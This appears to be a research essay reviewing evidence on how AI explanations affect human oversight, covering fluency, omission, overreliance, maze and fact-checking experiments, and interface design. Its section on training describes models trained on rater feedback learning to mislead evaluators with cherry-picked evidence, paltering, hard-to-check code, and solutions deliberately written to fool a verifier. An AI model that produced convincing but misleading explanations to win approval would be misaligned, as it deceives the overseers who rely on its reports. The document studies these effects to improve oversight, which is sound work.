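Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information processing fluency. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz demonstrated its effect in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999) with short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They printed some in colours that stood out from the background and others in colours that were hard to read. People judged the easily read statements to be true somewhat more often, although the colour was unrelated to whether they were true.

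Relying on fluency is often sensible because familiar statements are easier to read, and statements that people encounter often are more likely to be true than ones a stranger has just made up. Fluency is a much less useful cue with language models, whose wrong answers can read as smoothly as their right ones. For example, the line about clause 9 would read just as easily if the lease had no clause 3 and the answer were correct.

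Fluency can also affect how well people think they understand something. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one such error the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then write out step by step how the devices work. When people rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and film plots. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people easily notice a missing fact but can mistake a rough idea of how the parts fit together for a full causal account.

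A rater reading the lease rationale could make a similar mistake. "Clause 9 sets a notice period of one month" sounds like it explains when the tenant may leave, and the rater would notice that the explanation is incomplete only if they tried to list every condition for giving notice.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that because people cannot investigate everything, they use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question enough. Anyone who can produce that feeling without producing understanding can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find the errors. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which give believers a satisfying explanation for almost everything, and the simple numbers that institutions use to rank people and performance.

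One could object that clarity often comes from understanding, and that a rater with forty leases has to stop somewhere. Nguyen accepts that people need to treat clarity as a sign that they can stop inquiring. His argument is about material designed to exploit that shortcut, and he is writing about whole systems of thought, which shape a person's later questions as well as the answer to one. Whether a single line of AI text can have this effect is an empirical question.

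The most direct test of the illusion of understanding with AI outputs is an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021), which Shymanski and colleagues summarise. People without technical training saw explanations of individual predictions and tended to overestimate how well they understood the system. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they had to answer questions about how it behaved, much as in the experiments with zips and toilets. The study measured perceived understanding, but not whether it led people to accept more wrong outputs.

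Kim and colleagues found that participants asked fewer follow-up questions when wrong answers came with explanations. This is the closest evidence for Nguyen's claim, because he predicts that people will end their inquiry. But explanations also legitimately answer some questions, and Kim and colleagues did not measure the feeling of clarity, so the result is consistent with his account but does not confirm it.

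Researchers have barely studied the effect of fluency separately from other features of an explanation. The experiments on length also changed the content, and Sun and colleagues varied how certain the text sounded, which can vary while the text stays equally easy to read. A proper test would give people the same reasons in smooth or awkward wording and compare how many wrong outputs they accept.

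The fluency account predicts that people will accept an answer more often when its explanation is worded more plainly, even if nothing else changes. It makes no firm prediction about length, because a short text is easier to read but a longer one can supply connections that make the answer feel obvious. Forty plain steps could therefore mislead as much as one plain sentence. The account also implies that a raw reasoning trace full of false starts should persuade less than a tidy summary. Palod and colleagues found no such difference for wrong answers, though their samples were small.

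### True statements that omit the decisive one

The first two mechanisms could operate even if an explanation were false or empty, but omission misleads through true content. Even a faithful explanation can be incomplete. Some loss is unavoidable because a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would amount to the model itself, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*.

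Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed how much an omission can matter in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020). They built a model that made bail decisions using race and gender, which their participants, experts in law and criminal justice, considered unacceptable. They then described the model with short lists of if-then rules that reproduced its decisions closely but mentioned neither feature. Other information about a defendant can correlate with race and gender, so rules based on that information can give nearly the same results. The participants judged whether they would trust the model, and the misleading rule lists increased their trust by a factor of 9.8.

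Each rule list correctly predicted which defendants the model would release but misstated the model's reasons. A reader who tested the rules against the model's decisions would have found an almost perfect match and trusted the wrong explanation more. Similarly, a lease rater who opens clause 9 and confirms the notice period may come to trust the explanation more than they should.

The experiment measured trust in a whole model, not acceptance of individual wrong outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani also searched for rule lists that would mislead, so their result shows what a motivated designer could achieve, not how often ordinary explanations mislead. They did not show that brevity made the lists misleading, since a rule list ten times as long could have left out race and gender just as easily.

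A short calculation shows why a true reason can be such weak evidence. Let p be the share of AI answers that are right. Let a be the share of right answers for which the system can offer a true supporting reason, and b the share of wrong answers for which it can do the same. Once such a reason appears, the probability that the answer is right is

P(right | reason) = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

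Suppose that 80% of a system's answers are right and that it can find a true supporting reason for 95% of the right ones. A rater might assume that the system can find true support for only 20% of its wrong answers, and conclude that an answer with a true reason is 95% likely to be right. But a long document, such as a thirty-page lease, contains something true in favour of almost any answer. If the system can find support for 80% of its wrong answers, the correct figure is about 83%, barely above the 80% the rater should have started with. The rater overtrusts the answer by 12 points, entirely because they misjudged how easily the system can select true support for a wrong answer.

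These figures are invented, but they illustrate that how a system selects the clauses it shows matters more than how many it shows. A system that can pick any one clause from thirty pages will nearly always find one that seems to support its answer, so b is high. Adding two more clauses chosen the same way would hardly reduce b. Requiring the system to include whatever counts against its answer would reduce b sharply, because a wrong answer seldom looks convincing when the reader can also see the fact that refutes it.

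### Reasons for the wrong answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a false explanation adds to the effect of a false verdict. In a preregistered experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3, which had been told which verdict to defend.

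The table gives the average belief after the AI's verdict, calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' regression.

| Headline and verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI calls it true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, AI calls it false | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headline, AI calls it false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| True headline, AI calls it true | 3.62 | 3.77 |

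Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself. Compared with a right verdict, it raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.0. Adding an explanation to the wrong verdict moved belief a further quarter of a point in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline. With wrong verdicts alone, people still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but with explanations added, they believed the false ones more.

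Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and they call the deceptive ones more persuasive. A simpler reason for the difference may be that people who already lean towards the right answer have little to revise when an honest explanation agrees with them. The effect also depended on the material. When another 610 people judged trivia statements, a wrong verdict with an explanation did not sway them significantly more than a wrong verdict alone.

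The logic of the explanations made some difference. Danry and colleagues called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict's, and invalid otherwise. When the AI called a false headline true, readers believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid, by an estimated 0.35 points. When the AI called a true headline false, validity made no significant difference. The presence of a reason therefore cannot fully explain how readers responded, since at least some of them considered whether the reason supported the verdict.

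The lease rationale is invalid in this sense, because a one-month notice period doesn't guarantee that the tenant may give notice now, but readers will notice the flaw only if they suspect an exception. Park and colleagues likewise found that people noticed missing premises much less often than contradictions. Danry and colleagues used explanations with false content, so their experiment doesn't directly test true but incomplete explanations. The nearest evidence on those comes from Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray study, where relatively correct explanations made doctors more likely to agree with wrong findings.

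In the headline experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more influenced by its wrong verdicts, but trust did not change how much the explanations added to that influence. If explanations worked mainly by making the AI seem competent, their effect might have varied with trust, although people rated their trust only after the task. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more when the AI defended them with an explanation. This could be an illusion of understanding, since knowing a little about a topic may make a false reason easier to follow.

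A misleading explanation can also impair people's judgment after they stop using the AI. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and an explanation. People who saw incorrect explanations beside correct advice performed worse, both while using the AI and when they later classified buildings by themselves. The explanations had apparently taught them to look for the wrong features. A rater who learns from many rationales that notice depends on clause 9 could similarly stop looking for exceptions, though no experiment has tested whether explanations that omit information have this effect.

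### Training on what convinces raters

Developers partly determine the style of a model's explanations through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Raters who cannot tell whether a convincing answer is correct will reward it either way, so the model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

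In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. They compared answers from before and after the model was trained on human feedback. Although nobody had instructed the model to mislead, training made its outputs more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming task.

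The trained model misled people in different ways on the two tasks. On reading questions, it defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. On programming problems, it wrote incorrect code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. Selection by raters therefore favours whatever passes the checks they actually perform, which isn't always crisp text.

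In 2025, researchers who reviewed the study's code disputed this result on the forum LessWrong. They reported that bugs had made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and they did not find the effect when they corrected and reran one of the experiments. The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what normal training does, although the underlying concern doesn't depend on them.

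*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues, adds some separate support for that concern and links it to omission. The researchers classified misleading language in AI outputs, including paltering, which is using true but selective statements to create a false impression. They found that training on human feedback made misleading language more common, and that prompting models to reason step by step increased paltering and empty rhetoric in particular. The line about clause 9 would count as paltering. The study measured what models write, so it doesn't show how many people the statements would have fooled.

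Training can also make a model's solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that this happened when they trained a model only to reach correct answers to school mathematics problems. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking the heavily optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

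Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that a smaller model could verify. In some rounds it had to write correct solutions that the smaller model would accept, and in others it had to write wrong ones that would fool it. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the solutions written to be correct and less accurate at checking those written to deceive. Training the model to write easily checked solutions also improved its accuracy less than training on correct answers alone could have.

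These experiments date from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. School mathematics also has definite answers to train against, which a lease dispute may not. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of training should matter. Clear writing helped people when the reward also required a correct answer, while optimising for acceptance alone made errors harder to catch.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, scores reasoning traces separately for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on both. But an AI model did the scoring, so the result doesn't show that human overseers would catch more errors. The line about clause 9 would score well on legibility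 and poorly on coverage, and rewarding legibility alone wouldn't make it more likely to include clause 3.

### Where the mechanisms predict different results

Researchers can distinguish the three mechanisms that involve readers by changing one feature of an explanation for a wrong answer and keeping the rest fixed. For each mechanism, the table gives the expected effect of such a change on the share of wrong outputs that readers accept, assuming that mechanism acts alone.

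| Change to the explanation | Sign of competence | Ease of reading | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an empty reason to a bare answer | Rises | Rises if it makes the answer feel clear | No change |
| Add true but irrelevant detail | Rises | Falls if the text becomes harder to follow | Little change |
| Put the same content in plainer words | Little change | Rises | No change |
| Add the fact that refutes the answer | Rises or stays the same | Depends on the wording | Falls |

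The existing evidence does not favour a single account. People were more confident in longer texts, which fits the competence account best. The effect of invalid logic and the harm done by poor explanations suggest that people read for content, at least when a flaw is visible. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between one argument and three. The omission account predicts this result when the extra arguments all support the same conclusion and still leave out the missing fact.

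The last row matters most for the lease, and it has been tested least. If omission causes most of the harm, adding a sentence about clause 3 should make raters reject the wrong "yes", even though the explanation gets longer. If raters mainly respond to signs of competence, they could take the extra sentence as more evidence of care and accept the answer anyway. In the first case, plainer wording would help by making the refuting fact easier to spot, but it might do harm when the explanation leaves that fact out.

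Selection in training should produce differences between successive models rather than between texts. If raters reward short, confident reasons, wrong answers will increasingly come with them, and the same will happen with long reasons if raters prefer those. In the earlier formula, b rises until a true supporting reason is as common beside wrong answers as beside right ones, at which point seeing one no longer helps the rater tell them apart. An explanation format that worked well with one model could therefore stop working with its successor, even if its length and layout stayed the same.

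## When does a brief explanation help people catch errors?

The lease rater has to search thirty pages to find the mistake in the answer about notice, and a rater with forty leases may reasonably decide not to bother. An explanation that cut the search to a minute could change that decision. The best argument against worrying about brief explanations is that people rely on an AI when checking takes more effort than it seems worth, so an explanation that makes checking easy should lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs.

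Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed and tested this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as a choice, though often an unconscious one, in which people weigh the effort of each strategy against its expected benefit. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on cognitive bias or misplaced trust.

### Accepting, checking or doing the task alone

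An overseer can accept the AI's answer, check it with the help of the explanation, or ignore the AI and do the task alone. Suppose that a right decision is worth 20 minutes of effort to the rater, a wrong decision is worth nothing, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Each strategy then has the value

value = 20 × P(right decision) − minutes spent

The figures below are invented.

| Strategy | Minutes | Right decisions | Value |
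|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unread | 0 | 80% | 16 |
| Do the task alone | 10 | 95% | 9 |
| Check an explanation that is hard to follow | 8 | 95% | 11 |
| Check an explanation that is easy to follow | 1 | 95% | 18 |

Without an explanation, the rater does best by accepting everything, even though that lets every error through. The hard explanation doesn't change this, but the easy one does. In general, checking beats accepting when

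V × (q − p) > c

where V is the value of a right decision, p is the share of AI answers that are right, q is the chance of a right decision after checking, and c is the cost of checking. Here, the rater will check only if it takes less than three minutes.

Explanations should help most when a task is hard but its explanation is easy to check. If doing the task alone took one minute, the rater would do that anyway, so an explanation could do little to reduce overreliance. Higher stakes should reduce overreliance with or without an explanation. If a right decision were worth 80 minutes, doing the task alone (66) would beat accepting the AI's answer (64) even without an explanation.

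V is the decision's value to the person checking, which may be much less than its value to the tenant. Accepting everything may therefore make sense for a rater even when it is bad for the people who depend on the result.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that unaided people achieved in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a path drawn on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

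The table compares how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The estimates come from the researchers' statistical models, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. A difference is clear when its interval excludes zero. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, since many are too large to be differences between proportions. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 5.7 times as high in one condition as in the other, as when people accept 50% of wrong suggestions in one and 15% in the other.

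| Expected to have more overreliance | Expected to have less | Mazes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone, medium mazes | Suggestion alone, small mazes | Both sizes | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Suggestion alone | Drawn path | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion alone | Drawn path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion alone | Drawn path | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions | Drawn path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
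| Written directions | Drawn path | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Drawn path | Path that stops at the wall | Large | 1.48 (−0.49 to 3.60) |
| Bonus of 1 cent | Bonus of 50 cents | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Suggestion alone, with bonuses | Drawn path, with bonuses | Large | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path clearly reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference in small ones (10 by 10), which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes (25 by 25), but the evidence was inconclusive.

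The second experiment is the most useful for judging brief explanations, because the written directions described the same kind of route as the drawn path and left nothing out. But people had to trace every turn on the maze to check them. The directions did not reduce overreliance compared with the bare suggestion, in mazes of any size. The researchers separately recruited the 170 people who saw directions and compared them with the path groups from the first experiment, so they did not randomly assign people to the two formats. Even so, the result suggests that a complete explanation won't help much if it takes a lot of work to check.

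In the third experiment, the researchers made errors in large mazes more obvious. For 16 people, the path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw about three wrong suggestions, or about 45 across the group, so the true acceptance rate could be well above zero. The result does show that people can readily reject an AI's answer when they can see that it is wrong.

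In the fourth experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct answer than when they earned 1 cent. The drawn path also helped these new participants, which replicates the main result.

In the fifth experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer rose or fell after each choice to measure how much pay they would give up for the explanation. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for the drawn path than for written directions, and about 17 more than they gave up for the path in small mazes. These preferences fit the theory, but 19 credits were worth only about two cents. People also don't reliably prefer the safer explanation. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment preferred the text explanations that misled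 them most.

### A cheap check that reveals nothing

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because an unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right, and any path to a wrong exit has to cross a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every wrong suggestion a route that exposed the mistake, so that poor explanations would not confuse the results. A short reason for a medical or factual answer usually contains nothing that would expose a mistake so clearly, and neither does the line about clause 9.

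The invented figures from the earlier calculation about true reasons show what this does to the choice between strategies. There, the system could find a true supporting reason for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose the rater accepts an answer whenever its reason turns out to be true and rejects it otherwise. The share of right decisions is then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80

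This is no better than accepting every answer without reading it. But if the rater believes only 20% of wrong answers have true support, they will expect 92% of their decisions to be right.

Now suppose that a right decision is worth 80 minutes, so that a rater without an explanation would do the task alone. If looking up clause 9 takes half a minute, the rater expects this quick check to be worth 73.1, compared with 66 for reading the whole lease, and so chooses it. The quick check is actually worth 63.5, less than reading the lease. If reading the lease catches 95% of wrong answers, overreliance rises from 5% to 80%, because the rater has replaced a thorough check with an easy but uninformative one.

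Several experiments found that explanations increased overreliance. The cost-benefit account doesn't predict this on its own, because it implies that an explanation that doesn't make checking easier will leave overreliance unchanged. The increase makes sense if people also misjudge how much they can learn from a check.

The account can also be too flexible, because almost any null result could be attributed to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations because the reviews were too easy to judge and the reasons for the logic answers were too hard to follow. That is plausible, but Bansal and colleagues didn't measure how much effort checking took.

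The researchers' earlier work is also a reason for caution. Before the maze experiments, they preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both early because no large effect appeared. They suspect that even the longer version, with five paragraphs, was too easy, and many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. Still, the supporting evidence comes from mazes, and the researchers had not found it in a task much closer to ordinary oversight. Vasconcelos also told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand.

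*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared partial explanations with full ones in another experiment, in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with the help of AI suggestions. Across this and a companion experiment, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, perhaps because people could check a suggested correction against the sentence in front of them. Full explanations reduced it more, making this one of the few direct comparisons in which a sparser explanation did worse than a fuller one.

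### Tasks that are hard to search and tasks that are hard to judge

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite of the pattern the maze results might suggest, in which brief explanations help most on hard tasks. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

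The researchers studied 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. They chose ones where most people in a pilot had favoured a different answer from the AI's, so that agreement with it would seldom be a coincidence. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI help:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five professions. Scores ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

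People accepted more wrong predictions as the biographies got harder, with or without highlights. On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people without them, but this advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039). The reported odds ratios imply that the advantage disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of unaided people agree. Above that difficulty, people seemed to accept more wrong predictions with highlights than without.

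The evidence for harm on the hardest biographies is weak. Many of the difficulty scores fell between 0.4 and 0.5, and when the researchers analysed easy, medium and hard biographies separately, highlights made no significant difference in any group. At every level of difficulty, people agreed with wrong predictions more often with AI help than when they worked alone, so the highlights at best undid part of the harm from the prediction.

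The two sets of results are compatible because "hard" means different things in them. A large maze takes a long time to search, but anyone can recognise a valid path. A hard biography fits several professions, though it is no longer than an easy one, and highlighting "patients" doesn't settle whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against. The same problem may explain why the four-factor lists in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment didn't help clinicians reject a bad drug.

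The lease is hard in both ways. A good explanation could help the rater find clause 3 faster, but the rater would still need to know enough about leases to see why the clause matters.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. This account applies to both mazes and biographies. Showing how the AI reached its answer often doesn't help people verify it.

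They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check even when finding it could take an extremely long time. For example, deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no linked points match may require an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

An incomplete explanation can still work in this way. Fok and Weld suggest that a path covering 90% of the route through a maze would probably still help, because the person has little left to search. But a path like this would fail if the question were which of three exits is closest, because a valid path to one exit doesn't prove that the others are further away. People would need to see the shortest path to each. Fok and Weld did not test these conjectures, but the example of the exits explains the problem with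 the lease well, because whether the tenant may give notice depends on every clause that could prevent it, and the rationale shows only one.

An invalid certificate may also fail to prove an answer wrong, even when a valid one would prove it right. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that route is invalid, but there could be another route to the same exit. An overseer who rejects every answer with a bad explanation will therefore reject some right answers.

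To support their argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation also did better.

Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification in studies whose results were already available. Those results may have influenced their judgements and made the pattern look neater than it is. Whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone also depends on how good each is alone, and it doesn't show how many wrong outputs people accepted. A stronger test would have people who don't know the results rate how easily each explanation lets someone verify the output, then compare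 those ratings with how often people accepted wrong outputs.

### Retrieved passages and generated reasons

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether checkable material works better than plausible reasons. In the experiment, 162 people judged AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked closest in wording to the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

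The acceptance rates below are calculated from the overall acceptance and accuracy that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Discrimination and cut-off are calculated from these acceptance rates. The times are averages for correct judgements.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Cut-off (c) | Seconds |
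|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 | 45.8 |
| Three retrieved passages | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 | 25.4 |

People who saw the explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who saw the passages. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, and people were equally confident in their judgements. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The passages made people more cautious, so they also rejected more right answers.

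The set-up probably explains some of this gap. Participants in the explanation group were told that a different AI would check each answer, so they may have treated the explanation as a second opinion. They also had no article to consult. The wrong answers contained invented details, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada, which a paragraph from the article would easily expose. Passages might help less when an answer is wrong because of an exception stated elsewhere.

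Retrieved passages could still help with the lease, because a search for paragraphs about notice could return both clause 3 and clause 9. A model prompted to justify "yes" would be more likely to omit clause 3.

For simple facts such as a location, people were about equally accurate whether they had the explanation, the passages or the full article. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as lists and summaries, people with the explanation were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. People with the passages were also less accurate than the full-article group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

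Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define a verifiability score in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They sort AI answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without a justification. They then measure how often raters judge the answers in each group correctly with the justification, and average the four rates. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

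In one test, 19 students judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, such a small difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped.

The researchers' larger tests used AI raters, whose judgements had agreed moderately with the students'. More accurate models tended to produce less verifiable justifications, and the loss was concentrated on wrong answers. Rewording justifications or adding suitable expressions of confidence didn't reliably help. The score rose when the researchers added information from outside the original justification, either by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same problem or by checking its facts independently. If people respond in the same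 way, making a weak reason shorter and clearer won't make the error behind it easier to catch.

Even useful evidence helps only if people look at it. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites an experiment in which experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could still trust wrong answers too much when these came with helpful-looking diagrams. In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people copied colleagues who used AI output without checking it. Making checks easier was not enough to solve the problem, but letting people see when others checked was. The simulations used no human data, so they only suggest how a workplace might undo the benefits seen in individuals.

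### Brief and checkable, or brief and plausible

The evidence supports distinguishing brief explanations that people can use to test an answer from those that only make it sound reasonable. To test an answer, overseers need an explanation containing something that they can inspect quickly with the knowledge they have, and that would look different if the answer were wrong. An explanation that only makes the answer sound reasonable would look much the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

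Whether a quoted source line is enough to check an AI's answer depends on the question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a quotation from a trusted biography settles the matter. A line from clause 9 of a lease also settles what notice period that clause sets. If the AI answers that the tenant may give notice now, the same line can't establish that, but a line from clause 3 would show at once that the answer is wrong, provided the rater knows when the tenant moved in.

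A failing test case is stronger evidence, but only that a fault exists. Suppose an AI reviewer reports that a program for identifying leap years is faulty, and gives the year 1900 as an example. The overseer can run the program, see that it calls 1900 a leap year, and look up that it wasn't one. That takes a minute and proves the fault without the overseer having to read the code. A passing test proves much less, because the program could handle 2023 and 2024 correctly and still be wrong about 1900. If an AI chose which passed tests to list, the list could also be as selective as the line about clause 9.

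A one-sentence reason is usually plausible but incomplete, like the line about clause 9. Adding "and no other clause prevents it" would complete that reason, but the rater would again have to read the other twenty-nine pages to check the addition.

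## What should an oversight interface show, and when?

An AI that answers the question about notice can also search the lease for relevant clauses, and an interface could show the rater those clauses without the answer. The interface could then add the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score. Each addition leaves the rater less to work out but makes it easier to accept the AI's conclusion without checking it.

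In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested these layers separately at Google DeepMind. Raters judged the factual accuracy of single sentences that Google's Gemini model had written for real users. A second AI, also built on Gemini, split each sentence into claims, searched the web for supporting and contradicting evidence, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

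### Why people checked only the uncertain sentences

The AI checker was more accurate than human raters across all 1,918 sentences, so handing every sentence to raters would have made the results worse. But the AI and the raters made different mistakes. The table compares the AI with the majority vote of several unaided raters, using trained fact-checkers' labels as the standard. The first row follows from the other two.

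| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Majority of raters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People did better than the AI only on the 280 sentences where it was unsure. If they judge those and the AI judges the rest, overall accuracy rises to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so they may have slightly overestimated it.

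This division of labour gives better labels, but more than half of the AI's mistakes would never reach a person, because about 125 of its roughly 236 wrong verdicts were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. If an AI overlooks clause 3 in nearly every run, it will answer "yes" with high confidence, and the lease rater will not be asked about it.

### Quotations without a verdict

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The researchers then compared sentences the AI judged correctly with those it judged incorrectly, whether or not the raters had seen its verdict.

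Search results with selected quotations came closest to the ideal. When the AI was right, raters with this display were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The next table shows these results as agreement with the AI's verdict. For the two fullest displays, agreement with wrong verdicts is estimated from the researchers' regression coefficients. Discrimination and cut-off are calculated from the agreement rates.

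| Shown to raters | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Discrimination (d′) | Cut-off (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 36.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 57% | 0.89 | −0.63 |
| The same, with confidence as well | 84% | about 54% | 0.89 | −0.55 |

Quotations mainly helped raters tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts removed nearly all of that benefit and made raters much more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Raters who saw this added material agreed with wrong verdicts at a rate about 19 percentage points higher than unaided raters did, even though the screen displayed warnings in several places that the material could be misleading.

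The quotations were sparse, a short selection from a longer list of search results. Overall, raters were correct 67.3% of the time unaided, 68.7% with only the search results, and 73.3% with the quotations as well. The difference between the two assisted groups was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the selection made raters less accurate. The AI had searched for contradicting as well as supporting material, unlike a system that looks only for a clause to justify its "yes".

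The experiment provides weaker evidence about which layer causes the problem. Showing a verdict with a confidence score significantly increased overreliance, while showing a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict did not. But the estimated harm from one of the latter two displays was almost as large (a regression coefficient of −0.343, against −0.356 for the verdict with confidence). Raters shown quotations were also not significantly more accurate overall than raters shown reasoning and verdicts. The argument for leaving out the verdict therefore depends mostly on the cases where the AI was wrong.

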